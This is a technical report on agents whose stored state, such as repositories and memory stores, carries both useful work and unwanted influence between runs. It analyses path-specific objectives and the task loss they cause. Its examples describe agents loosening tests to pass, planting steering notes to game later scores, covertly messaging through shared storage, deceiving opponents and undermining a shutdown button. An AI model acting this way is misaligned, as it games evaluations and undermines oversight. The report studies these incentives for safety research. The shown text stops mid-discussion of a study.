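# Task loss when an AI agent's useful work and its unwanted influence pass through the same stored state

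## Separate runs, shared storage and the incentive to affect later runs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools in a loop, for example to read files, run programs and write output. Its output often remains in storage after it stops. A coding agent leaves commits in a repository, a support agent leaves notes about a customer, and the next agent reads them. This stored material is often what the user asked for, but it also lets one run influence the next, sometimes in unwanted ways. Researchers have proposed scoring agents so that unwanted influence doesn't raise their scores, but this causes problems when the useful work and the unwanted influence pass through the same storage.

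A *run* is an agent's work on a task from start to end, with its own score. Most of the research literature calls it an episode. *Shared persistent state* is anything a run can change that remains for later runs to read, such as a repository, a folder of saved files or a memory store. *Cross-run influence* is any effect, helpful or harmful, of one run on what a later run does or scores. For example, a run that fixes a bug influences every later run that would have encountered it.

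Operating systems already separate state that ends with a run from state that persists. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes a design in which each agent is an ordinary process on a Unix-like machine, and sorts the agent's state by how long it lasts. Process memory, including the contents of the model's context window (the text it can take into account at one time), disappears when the process ends. Environment variables, which are short named settings, pass to a child process as a copy, so the child's edits never reach the parent. Files outlast the process, and any other process with permission can open them. The files are the design's shared persistent state, and agents use them for long-term memory and coordination.

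### Why agents keep anything between runs

A context window is finite, and a model on its own carries little or nothing from one session to the next. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, give the example of a software agent that has to add a feature to a large repository, run the tests and open a pull request (a request to merge the change). Without stored notes to consult, the agent must keep the repository's structure, the project's conventions and its own progress in one fragile prompt. Stored state also spares the agent repeated work and lets it adapt to a user or a codebase without changing the model's weights.

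*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) measures the benefit of memory using linked sequences of tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In each sequence, one run establishes a fact that a later run needs, and an automatic check confirmed that the later run had no other way to get it. Agents without memory succeeded on none of these dependent tasks, while agents with memory had success rates between 0.55 and 1.00. Because the tasks were designed to be impossible without memory, the result does not show how often real work depends on earlier runs, only that agents use the stored facts when it does.

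### Code, files and memory entries

In a code repository, one run may commit a date parser that a later run calls instead of writing its own, as the maintainers wanted. But if the first run also loosened a failing test so that its commit would pass, later runs inherit the loosened test and score higher for code that does not work. The parser and the loosened test are in the same commit, so the maintainers would lose the parser if they discarded the commit.

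Saved files can also carry both wanted and unwanted influence between runs. An agent in Ke's design can usefully influence its next run by writing its progress to a file, restarting itself with an empty context window and continuing from the file. But a file can also pass instructions to runs that were supposed to work independently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages through an unsanctioned shared store.

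The word "memory" can also refer to notes that an agent keeps only until the current task ends. *EvoMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, calls these in-episode memory and reserves "cross-episode memory" for what carries over from earlier attempts to later ones. Only cross-episode memory is shared persistent state. In the customer-support tasks that Mishra and Mishra designed, a later run can use a memory entry to refund the amount a customer agreed to in an earlier conversation, which is a wanted effect. It can also confidently ship to the customer's old address because the entry is out of date, which is an unwanted one. When the experimenters made 30 per cent of the records stale, the success rate of one memory design, a hybrid of a fact store and text retrieval, fell by 25 percentage points. This was the only harm from stale records that remained significant after statistical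 correction. An entry can also have no effect. In the tasks where a fact had changed along the way, retrieval gave the agent the correct latest value 55 times, and the agent acted on it 30 times.

An earlier run can change a later run's score without changing what the later run does. In early trials of the same benchmark, some agents issued a refund during the run that was only meant to establish the amount. The later run was then scored as a success because the refund was already in the database. Mishra and Mishra responded by counting a success only if the required condition changed from false to true during the run itself. Of 9,940 runs, 22 began with the condition already met, and those now count as failures. An earlier run that does the job too soon therefore now lowers the later run's score instead of raising it.

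### What survives, and the safety argument that does not

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of 435 works, gives the broadest inventory of what agents keep. It defines an agent as "always-on" if its behaviour depends on state from before the current prompt or task, even if it runs only once a day. This state includes records of past interactions, facts, user preferences, reusable procedures, open tasks, material shared with other agents, and conditions that trigger an action. Each item also has information that governs its use: who authorised it, which users and tasks it applies to, where it came from, and when it expires. Ding and colleagues treat payments, sent messages and other outside consequences separately because the agent no longer controls them, but say each should remain traceable to the stored record that led to it.

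Their claim about safety starts with how a designer reasons about an agent that forgets everything between tasks. If the current prompt is clean and the agent has authority for each tool call, the designer can conclude that the agent is behaving well, because nothing earlier can affect it. That inference fails once stored material can shape or authorise the next action. Each step of today's run may pass inspection while the fault lies in a note from last month. In one of their examples, a preference for fast checkout builds up over many conversations until the agent treats it as permission to skip the confirmation on a purchase, so no single conversation contains the mistake.

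Ding and colleagues conclude that the single-episode safety argument no longer holds, except where state is truly disposable. This is a fairly modest point of logic. It removes a guarantee but does not establish that agents with memory usually misbehave. The point matters in practice because little work exists on repair. By their count, 269 of the 435 works deal with retrieving stored state, while only 27 offer any way to roll back decisions that a bad record affected. They caution that the collection is not a census, but they searched deliberately for work on governance and rollback, so the low figure is less likely to result from where they looked.

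### Why take the motive away

If bad records are hard to undo, a designer may prefer to give runs no reason to plant them. An alternative is to write a reward that scores every effect on later runs, rewarding the parser and penalising the loosened test. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study learners whose behaviour changes their later inputs. They consider writing such a reward intractable in real settings, since it would need a value for every possible strategy and side effect, and propose managing incentives instead. If a learner gains nothing from changing its future inputs, the designer discourages a whole class of strategies without having to list them.

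Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, make a similar argument about parts of the world they call delicate, meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Their example is a person's political beliefs. Few people would want to specify which beliefs a recommendation system should promote, and it seems safer if the system has no incentive to change them. A memory store is a less dramatic case, but it has some of the same difficulty. It is much harder for a maintainer to state how a set of notes should influence an agent's judgement over the next fifty runs than to state whether a test should pass.

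Removing an agent's incentive to cause an effect is weaker than forbidding the effect. Krueger and colleagues point out that a behaviour may still occur incidentally without an incentive, and that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to keep them fixed. For stored state this difference looks like an advantage, because nobody wants an agent that tries to leave the repository as it found it. But the approach relies on accidental effects being mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call that property stability, and they regard proving it as an open problem.

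### A diagram of the incentive

This report has so far used "motive" and "incentive" loosely. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes them precise with *causal influence diagrams*. A causal influence diagram is a graph of arrows with no cycles and three kinds of node: decisions, utilities (the rewards the agent maximises), and everything else. An arrow into a decision marks information available when the agent decides, and any other arrow means that one variable directly affects another. No arrow leaves a utility node.

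In a diagram of the coding case, an arrow goes from the run's *action* to the *repository*. Two arrows go from the repository, one to the present run's *test score* and one to the *later run*, and a final arrow goes from the later run to the *later score*. The later run also makes decisions, but the results of Everitt and colleagues cover only a single decision. We therefore fix in advance how the later run will respond to whatever it finds, which lets us treat it as an ordinary variable.

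An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it can change its reward by way of that variable. The formal definition compares two quantities. One is the expected reward when the agent acts optimally. For the other, keep the optimal action everywhere except at the variable *X*, and give *X* the value it would have had under some alternative action *d*. If for every optimal policy

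E[reward, with *X* as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[reward],

given what the agent knew when it chose, there is an instrumental control incentive on *X*.

As an invented example, suppose the best action is to write a working function, which earns a test score of 1, and *d* is to do nothing, which earns 0. The later run scores 0.9 on average if it finds the function and 0.4 if it does not. If only the test score counts as reward, resetting the repository to its do-nothing value lowers the reward from 1 to 0, so there is an incentive on the repository. Resetting the later run to what it would have done without the function leaves the reward at 1, so there is no incentive on the later run. If the later score also counts, the optimal total is 1.9, and resetting only the later run lowers it to 1.4, so the agent now has an incentive on the later run too.

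Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through *X* to a utility node. "Admits" means that the incentive is possible given the arrows alone. If no such path exists, either the action cannot change *X* or *X* cannot change the reward, so resetting *X* makes no difference. For any diagram with such a path, they construct numerical relations under which the incentive appears. Whether a particular system has the incentive, and how strong it is, depends on magnitudes that the graph leaves out.

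The test also requires a diagram with the right arrows. Causal diagrams are poorly suited to arrows that change over time, which is a problem for a repository whose contents determine what later runs look at. The test also excludes side effects by design. In the version of the coding diagram where only the test score counts, every optimal action might change the later run, and it would still be correct to conclude that the agent has no incentive to change it.

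### Which scores count

The analysis above depends on whether the later run's score counts toward the earlier run's reward. Sometimes designers include it on purpose. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes training in which rewards that span several episodes determine which memories an agent keeps or revises, so the incentive to affect later runs is intended. In other cases designers include the later score unintentionally. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, warns that calling a period an episode does not stop training from rewarding effects beyond it, so one has to examine what the training process reinforces.

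Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a game where an agent chooses in each round to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by one point, so the previous choice acts as a small piece of stored state. A learner trained to maximise only the current round's reward should always defect, and ordinary learners trained that way almost always did. The experimenters then added an outer procedure that trained a population of learners in parallel and periodically replaced the weakest with copies of the strongest. With large populations, the agents often began to cooperate, although each learner's reward for a round was unchanged. Q-learning, another standard method, produced cooperation without the outer procedure. In three of five trials it settled on cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, apparently because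 its current choice correlated with its previous one. These are very small learners in a game built to expose the effect, so the percentages can't be applied to language-model agents. But the mechanism is general enough to matter, because selecting agents by later results can favour behaviour that improves those results, even when the stated objective leaves them out.

If the later score enters the coding agent's reward, two paths lead from the action to reward. Both go through the repository, but one then leads to the test score, while the other goes through the later run to the later score. A path-specific objective counts only effects along chosen paths, so it can exclude the later run. But if it does this by scoring the action as though the repository had not changed, it also removes the reward for writing the function.

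## How a path-specific objective removes an incentive

A path-specific objective scores each action in a partly hypothetical world. One chosen part of that world keeps the value it would have had if the agent had done something else, while the rest responds to the action as it would in reality. The agent therefore cannot raise its score by changing the chosen part. *Cutting* a causal path means leaving it out of the score in this way. The agent's actions still have effects along that path in the real world.

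### From a divided state to a score

Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for agents that act over many steps. The designer first divides the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S, which is everything else. A reward for the delicate part might be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of the possible values, as with political views, or nobody may trust the designers to write one. A reward may be unenforceable if Z is the machinery that computes it, because altering the machinery might also remove the penalty for doing so. The law may forbid rewarding an agent for moving Z, as with the market price of an asset. Or the designer may want to keep roles separate, for example because another agent relies on Z as a performance measure. This last case is closest to shared storage, where one run's files can determine another run's score.

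The designer then picks a default action, written ā, and assumes a policy for the agent's later actions, so that only the present action is left to choose. Next, the designer predicts how Z would develop after the default action, and this prediction is called the *baseline*. Finally, the designer computes the total reward of each candidate action *a*, letting S respond to *a* while holding Z at the baseline.

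Let U be the total reward and Z(*a*) the values that Z takes after action *a*. An ordinary agent maximises

U(*a*, Z(*a*)),

and a path-specific agent maximises

U(*a*, Z(ā)).

Strictly, the objective is U(*a*, Z(ā)) minus U(ā, Z(ā)), the reward of the default action. The second term is the same for every candidate action, so dropping it doesn't change which one scores highest.

Replacing Z(*a*) with Z(ā) is enough to remove the incentive. Z(ā) is the same whichever action the agent considers, so no action can score higher through its effect on Z. In a causal influence diagram, the substitution deletes the arrows into Z from the agent's actions and the robust state S, starting with the present decision. The arrows from S must be deleted too, because the agent could otherwise influence Z by changing S. No directed path then leads from the action through Z to the reward, so the diagram admits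 no instrumental control incentive on Z.

The reward can still depend on Z, and the agent can still observe Z and plan around it, but it cannot gain by changing Z. This holds only if the baseline does not depend on anything the action affects. If a designer used the value of Z observed after the agent acted as the baseline, the score would become the ordinary one again.

### The blocked path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route takes so much time that the agent earns only a small reward. A person, whose position is the delicate state, is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river.

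| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long way | reward 1, game ends | reward 1, game ends |
| Short way | nothing happens | reward 10, game ends |
| Barge | person falls in the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10. The example also includes a corrected reward that represents what the designer wants. It subtracts 11 for barging, so the ordinary agent scores −1. The example assumes that nobody has the corrected reward at training time, as would be true of a state that is hard to write a reward for, although in a case this simple the designer could train on it directly.

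The path-specific agent's baseline is the person's current position, so while the person is on the path, the agent is scored as if they stay there whatever it does. Barging and then taking the short way scores 0, because the short way is still blocked in the imaginary world. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it and earns 1 on both the ordinary and the corrected reward. The ordinary reward has fallen from 10 to 1, but the lost 9 points were available only by barging, and no agent can earn more than 1 on the corrected reward, so the designer loses nothing from the cut.

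The agent also adapts to changes that it had no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barged by accident. At the next decision, the person's current position is the river, so the short way now scores 10 and the agent takes it. This version averaged 1.43 on the ordinary reward and 0.9 on the corrected one. An agent that always went the long way would have done worse on the corrected reward, because it would have incurred the penalty for each accident without collecting the 10. This flexibility could be less desirable in a code repository, where an agent trained this way would have no reason to loosen a test to help later runs but could still benefit from a test that somebody else had loosened.

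### Three baselines

Farquhar and colleagues compare three ways of predicting the delicate state, Z. They regard the *policy baseline* as the most principled. The designer chooses a default policy that seems trustworthy and simulates how Z would develop under it, which requires a good simulator of the whole system. For a *state baseline*, the designer instead uses a rule for how Z tends to change from its present value, which works if the designer knows Z's natural course. For a *fixed-state baseline*, the designer freezes Z at its value when the agent decides. This requires only a record of that value and suits cases where Z would have changed little anyway.

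All three remove the incentive because none of them depends on the action the agent is considering. They differ in how closely the imaginary world resembles the one where the agent will act. For instance, if several people are working on a repository, a frozen copy will soon be out of date, and the agent will plan for files that no longer exist.

A bad default policy can do more damage than a stale copy. Suppose the designer of the ice-cream game had chosen barging as the default. The score would then be calculated as if the person were in the river from the next step on, whatever the agent did. Waiting at the blocked path and then taking the short way would score 10, even though the person would actually still be standing there. The agent would have no incentive to barge rather than wait, but it would have no reason to walk round either.

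Several earlier safety proposals fit the same scheme and differ mainly in their baseline. One is to learn a model of a user's preferences, freeze it and reward the agent according to the frozen copy, which amounts to a fixed-state baseline. Others use a reward function that depends on what would have happened without the agent's actions. In decoupled approval, the agent gets feedback on a different action from the one it took. Both of these approaches resemble policy baselines.

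### An older formula and the evidence it ignores

The idea goes back at least to Taylor and Olah (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. They wanted an AI system to choose an action that leads to a good outcome C while ignoring whatever the action does to some other variable B, such as whether people press a shutdown button. Their formula uses two probability distributions over actions, *d* and *d′*:

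v_*d*(*d′*) = E[U(C)], where A ~ *d*, A′ ~ *d′*, B ~ P(B | do(A)), C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

Here "do" means setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. The first action, A, determines B. The second action, A′, determines the outcome, with that value of B imposed. A distribution *d* is optimal if no *d′* scores better against *d*, so the baseline is the agent's own behaviour and the solution must be self-consistent.

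A small game in the post shows what this requires. The reward depends on the action and on whether the button ends up pressed.

| Action | Button afterwards | Reward with button pressed | Reward with button unpressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down at once | unpressed | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | pressed (by people) | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | unpressed | 0 | 9 |

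An ordinary agent destroys the button and collects 9. Under the formula, no single action is optimal. If the agent shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and with an unpressed button it would have done better to make 10 paperclips. But if it makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, and with the button pressed it would have done better to shut down. The only solution is to do each half the time. Both actions then score 5, so the agent has no reason to prefer either, but the real reward for both is 0. The only actions with a positive real reward, 5 and 9, interfere with the button, which the formula was meant to discourage. Even so, the agent's score no longer measures how well it is doing.

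A comment under the post pointed out that such an agent also ignores useful evidence about the button. Suppose the agent sees a coin land, and somebody presses the button exactly when the coin shows heads. A paperclip earns 3 if the button is pressed, and a staple earns 2 if it is not. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, for an average of 2.5. But the formula draws B from a separate imaginary round with its own coin toss, so the coin the agent sees carries no information about B. The agent therefore makes paperclips every time and averages 1.5. One participant replied that this is correct, because the coin matters only through the button and the agent is supposed to ignore that route. Others wanted a system to notice signs that people are about to shut it down and limit any damage, without trying to influence their decision.

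The formula of Farquhar and colleagues handles the coin better, at least in theory. It compares the two actions under the same chance events, and the policy baseline starts from the current state. If the coin has really landed heads, it has also landed heads in the imagined world, so the baseline predicts a button press and the agent makes a paperclip. A fixed-state baseline loses this advantage because it keeps the button unpressed until someone actually presses it.

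Neither baseline lets the agent foresee its own effects on the cut variable. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor and Olah, suggested using a second, fixed distribution over actions as the baseline. A commenter objected that if the default is to act at random, and people would never press the button in response, the agent will be sure that the button is unpressed and won't look at it. The same objection applies to stored state. A run whose notes will mislead the next run would plan as though the next run would read the default notes.

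Another commenter found a loophole in the reply's version, which conditions on the button being unpressed instead of setting it to unpressed. An agent could enter a lottery and arrange for the button to be pressed if it loses, so that conditional on the button being unpressed, it must have won. Setting the button from outside closes this loophole because it doesn't change the odds of winning. Taylor and Olah's formula and the 2022 method both set the button this way.

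### Drifting preferences in a recommendation system

The larger experiment in the 2022 paper reuses a simulation by Krueger and colleagues, in which a recommendation system picks articles for users of various types. Showing a user an article makes that type of user more interested in similar articles and also affects their loyalty, or how often they come back. When Krueger and colleagues added a procedure that periodically replaces weak recommenders with copies of strong ones, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also shifted faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the platform.

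They tried to prevent this with *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner inherits the changes it made. This worked in their simplest games but not in the recommendation simulation. Farquhar and colleagues say it failed there because the copies drifted apart over time instead of restarting from the state in which each new decision begins.

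Their own version had ten types of user and ten types of article and ran for 2,000 steps. The recommender, a small neural network, received a reward of 1 for each click. They treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought it wrong to try to change people's tastes but fine to win their loyalty with a good service. Every ten steps, the procedure used the path-specific score to select which recommenders to copy. One variant scored recommenders as if preferences were still at their starting values. Another used the preferences that would have developed under random recommendations. The third assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step.

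Across 100 random seeds, all three variants slowed preference drift compared with ordinary training, and the one with the random default policy did slightly better than the others. Accuracy was not meaningfully reduced, and loyalty changed at about the same rate as before. The extra computation added less than 15 per cent to training time. Context swapping slowed learning, which made it seem to reduce drift at first, but it later improved accuracy and ended with more drift.

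So little performance was lost largely because the simulation already treated preferences and loyalty as separate variables, so Farquhar and colleagues could cut one and leave the other. A good recommendation gets a click immediately, based on preferences it has not yet changed, and it also builds loyalty, which the score still counts. Neither benefit has to pass through the cut variable. The cut also affected only which recommenders the procedure copied, while each recommender still learned from real clicks by ordinary gradient descent. The experiment therefore shows that the method can sacrifice little performance when the useful work has its own route to the reward, but it does not estimate the loss when the work has no such route.

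Treating loyalty as safe may also have been a mistake. Krueger and colleagues worried about changes in who uses a platform as well as changes in what users like. In their example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract people with extreme views and put off moderate ones, and the system's performance will seem to improve. This effect passes through loyalty, so leaving loyalty uncut kept any reward for driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict, along with the reward for good service.

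### Why preferences drifted anyway

Preferences still drifted under the path-specific score, but more slowly. They drifted even when the recommendations were completely random, because users in this simulation always become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift because it keeps showing people the topic they already like. Part of the drift is therefore a by-product of the accuracy the designers wanted, and no change to the incentive will remove that part.

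The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prompt that makes users type a repository's name before deleting it, which prevents accidental deletions but not deliberate ones. A path-specific objective is most useful for systems like this, which withstand accidents but not deliberate attacks. One bad outcome from ordinary behaviour shows that a system is unstable. Showing that it is stable is harder, because anything that deliberate action can harm can also be harmed by some conceivable accident. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is an empirical matter and comes in degrees.

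They find stability plausible for things one can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand pressure from many sides, such as political opinions. Stability fails if the content a person finds most interesting would also radicalise them. A recommender that only tries to interest this person will radicalise them without having any incentive to do so. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, had identified a related problem, where an agent systematically influences a variable merely because the variable is statistically related to the reward. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses the broader term *impact incentive* for an agent's influence on a variable, whether the influence helps to raise the reward or is just a side effect. A path-specific objective removes the first kind of impact incentive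 but can leave the second.

It is hard to say how stable shared persistent state is. Version control and tests protect a repository against many accidents. A memory store has less protection. In Mishra and Mishra's experiment, stale records did harm even though no agent had tried to mislead another.

Farquhar and colleagues concede other difficulties besides stability. The designer has to draw the causal graph and choose its variables, and in real settings it is often unclear which variables to use. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot determine the path-specific score, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. The designer also has to observe at least part of the delicate state, which is hard if it consists of someone's beliefs. Deciding what counts as delicate is also an ethical choice. For stored state, choosing the variables looks like the most pressing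 difficulty. The recommendation simulation defined preferences and loyalty as separate variables, but a commit that contains both a useful parser and a loosened test has no such built-in division.

### Later uses and tests

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) groups various proposals for safe AI as path-specific objectives, all of which remove an instrumental control incentive. Papers from 2025 and 2026 seem to have borrowed parts of the method more often than they have trained agents with it. *MONA* (2025) uses the same graphical test to show that its agents have no control incentive over later states, but it removes the incentive by training each step on immediate reward and approval instead of substituting a baseline. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses the baseline to set a limit. It compares how users' preferences would develop under a proposed policy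 and under a reference policy, then rules out any policy that exceeds a cap on the total difference or on the shift in a single step. Such a cap would also limit drift that nobody had an incentive to cause, which the path-specific score ignores.

*Resist and Update* (2026) applies a similar substitution inside a language model while it is answering. A user who disagrees with the model may be supplying evidence, social pressure or both, and the model should respond only to the evidence. The method also runs the model on the prompt with the pressure removed, reads an internal value that reflects what the model is about to report, and moves the corresponding value in the original run towards it. In the experiments, this did better than the alternatives tested at resisting pressure while still accepting evidence. But the method corrects a trained model's answers without changing what the model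 was rewarded for in training.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests a path-specific objective directly, in two small games where one agent can deceive another. In the first, a player who is strong nine times out of ten decides whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees this choice decides whether to attack. The player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for choosing the action that suits its strength. Without any safeguard, it learns to defend every time, so that the opponent takes it to be strong even when it is weak. The researchers then cut the path from the player's choice to the opponent's decision, so that only the 1 point for a suitable action still depended on what the player did. It learned to defend when strong and retreat when weak. By the game's payoffs, this honesty lowers its average reward only from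 2.9 to 2.8.

In the second game, a player sees a number that the opponent cannot see and sends a signal, and the opponent bets on the number. The player usually earns its reward when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more by causing a particular wrong bet. As in the first game, the path-specific agent did not deceive the opponent, but this time it learned nothing. It could earn reward only by influencing the opponent's bet, so after the cut an honest signal scored no better than a false one. Sahbane and colleagues also tried *shielding*, which checks each new policy for deception and keeps a known safe policy if the check fails. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, but it needed a safe policy to start from and tested every possible situation, which may be impractical outside games this small.

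## How the cut removes useful work along with unwanted influence

A cut may remove no useful work, as in the ice-cream game, or leave the agent with nothing to learn from, as in the signalling game of Sahbane and colleagues. To tell such cases apart, a designer needs to measure how much useful work the cut has removed. The agent's reward is a poor measure of this, because part of it may have come from the influence the designer wanted to stop.

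### Task loss and lost reward

The *intended value* of an action, V(*a*), is what the designer would credit it with after looking at all its effects. It includes the action's costs and every wanted effect, however late, but gives no credit for reward gained through unwanted influence. Let *b* be the available action with the highest intended value, and *c* the action that scores highest under the cut. Then

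task loss = V(*b*) − V(*c*).

Task loss is never negative, and it is zero whenever the agent still picks a best action. The fall in measured reward can be much larger or smaller than the task loss, because it compares the rewards of two actions regardless of where those rewards came from.

Koen Holtman, who designs agents that plan in deliberately altered models of the world, illustrates the difference with a system that chooses five posts and shows them to a user one at a time. The user must click on each post to see the next. They click on a post about cats half the time. They click on a first post about pandas only 40 per cent of the time, but it makes them so keen on pandas that they click on every later panda post.

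Five cat posts bring about 0.97 clicks on average (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ...). Five panda posts bring 2.0 (0.4 × 5), so a system that maximises clicks shows pandas. If the designer instead scores each sequence with the user's opinions held fixed, every panda post has a 40 per cent chance of a click, the panda sequence scores about 0.66, and the system switches to cats.

The cut reduces expected clicks from 2.0 to 0.97. If the designer gives no credit for clicks that come from an interest the system itself created, pandas would bring only 0.66 clicks, so cats are the better choice and the task loss is zero. But if the website belongs to a zoo that wants people to become interested in pandas, all 2.0 clicks are intended and the same cut has a task loss of 1.03. Holtman describes the effect of the cut as under-investment in changing the user's opinion, which is good or bad depending on whether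 anybody wanted the opinion to change.

Task loss is therefore often impossible to measure, even though it is easy to define. Farquhar and colleagues could check the intended value in the ice-cream game because they had written the corrected reward themselves. They reported accuracy instead for their recommendation simulation, because they did not know what good behaviour towards users' preferences would be. Anyone who cuts a variable because its reward is hard to write will have the same problem, so how the loss arises is easiest to see with made-up numbers.

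### A coding agent with four options

Suppose a run can do one of four things to a repository. It can do nothing, patch a bug quickly, or fix the bug with a sound refactor, which reorganises the code to make later changes easier. It can also make the quick patch and leave a note that steers later runs into raising their scores without improving the software. The refactor and the patch get the same results on the tests at the end of the run.

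| Option | Cost | Test score | Wanted later gain | Unwanted later gain | Full reward | Intended value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick patch | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Sound refactor | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Patch with steering note | 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 10.5 | 2.5 |

The full reward adds the three gains and subtracts the cost. The intended value is the same sum without the unwanted gain. An agent trained on the full reward writes the steering note and gets a reward of 10.5, although the designer would have preferred the refactor. The designer can respond with a *repository cut*, which holds the whole repository at its baseline, or a *later-run cut*, which holds only the later runs at their baseline.

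| Option | Score under the repository cut | Score under the later-run cut | Intended value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick patch | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sound refactor | −3 | 1 | 7 |
| Patch with steering note | −1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Under the repository cut, the score comes from running the tests on the repository as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. No edit can make those tests pass, so the test score and both later gains are 0 for every option. The costs remain because they don't depend on the repository. The agent therefore does nothing, and the task loss is 7.

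Doing nothing still ranks first under a more generous baseline. If the designer chose the quick patch as the default action, the imagined repository would contain the patch whatever the agent did, and the four options would score 4, 3, 1 and 2.5. The ranking stays the same because changing the baseline adds the same amount to every score when all the benefits pass through the repository and none of the costs do.

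The later-run cut runs the tests on the agent's real edits and ignores only what later runs do with them. The steering note takes an extra 0.5 in effort and earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to write it. But the refactor takes 2 more in effort than the patch and earns nothing extra either, so the agent makes the quick patch, and the task loss is 4. The cut discourages both the note and the refactor because each takes extra effort that brings no return before the run ends.

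Measured by intended value, the uncut agent delivers 2.5, the agent under the repository cut 0, and the agent under the later-run cut 3. If the steering note is worthless to the designer but otherwise harmless, the repository cut is worse than no cut. If the note also does harm worth *h*, the uncut agent delivers 2.5 − *h*. Once *h* exceeds 2.5, an agent that does nothing is better, so even a large task loss can be worth accepting.

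The agent does nothing under the repository cut only because work lowers its score. Without that deduction, all four options score 0 and the agent is indifferent. It might do nothing, refactor or write the note, depending on habits it acquired elsewhere. If it chose at random, the average intended value would be 4.5. The refactor would be worth 10 without the deduction, so the expected task loss would be 5.5. Under the later-run cut, again without the deduction, the patch, the refactor and the patch with a note would tie at 4. A cut removes the agent's reason to write the note but doesn't give it a reason not to. Most agents do have some reason to do less work, if only a limit on time or output length, and even a weak one is enough to break these ties.

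### Where the useful work travels

The size of the loss depends on how much wanted value passes through the cut variable. Suppose the intended value of an action has two parts that add up:

V(*a*) = D(*a*) + W(*a*).

D is the direct part, which includes the costs and whatever reaches the designer without going through the cut variable. W is the wanted value that goes through it. The cut holds W constant, along with any unwanted gain that takes the same route, so the agent simply maximises D. The task loss is then

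[D(*b*) − D(*c*)] + [W(*b*) − W(*c*)].

The first bracket is never positive, because *c* has the highest direct value of any action. The loss therefore cannot exceed W(*b*) − W(*c*), the difference between the best action and the chosen action in wanted value that passes through the cut variable. Under the later-run cut, this difference is 6, but the patch has 2 more in direct value than the best action, so the loss is 4. Under the repository cut, the difference is 10, but doing nothing has 3 more in direct value, so the loss is 7. The limit no longer holds if an action's total value is not the sum of the two parts, for instance because an edit is worth more in one version of the repository than in another. In that case, a poor baseline can also lead the agent to choose a worse action.

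When the useful work doesn't pass through the cut variable, W is the same for every action and the cut causes no task loss. This happens when an agent answers a maintainer's question about the code and the answer goes straight to the maintainer. The designer can hold the repository at its baseline, and the agent will still try to answer well. Farquhar and colleagues' recommendation system came close to this case.

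When only part of the work's benefit passes through the cut variable, the loss depends on whether the part still counted happens to favour the right action. The later-run cut, for example, counts the refactor's test score but not its later benefits. If the refactor had taken 0.5 units of effort instead of 3, it would have been the easiest way to pass the tests. The agent would have chosen it, and the maintainers would have received the later gain of 6 even though the score didn't count it. Designers may often be lucky in this way, since clean code can be easier to get working, but they lose most where good work is slower and the benefit comes late.

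When all of the work is in the cut variable, D includes only the work's costs. This happens for all four options under the repository cut, and for any task whose only product is something for later runs to read.

In *SkillRise*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on sequences of three related tasks in simulated households, an online shop and science experiments. After each task except the last, the same model rewrites a document of general skills, which is the only thing it passes on to the next task. Each rewrite comes too late to affect the task just finished, so they reward it based on the results of later tasks, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per step. They reward the model for solving a task based on that task's own result. The reward for the first rewrite is 0.6 times the second task's result plus 0.36 times the third's.

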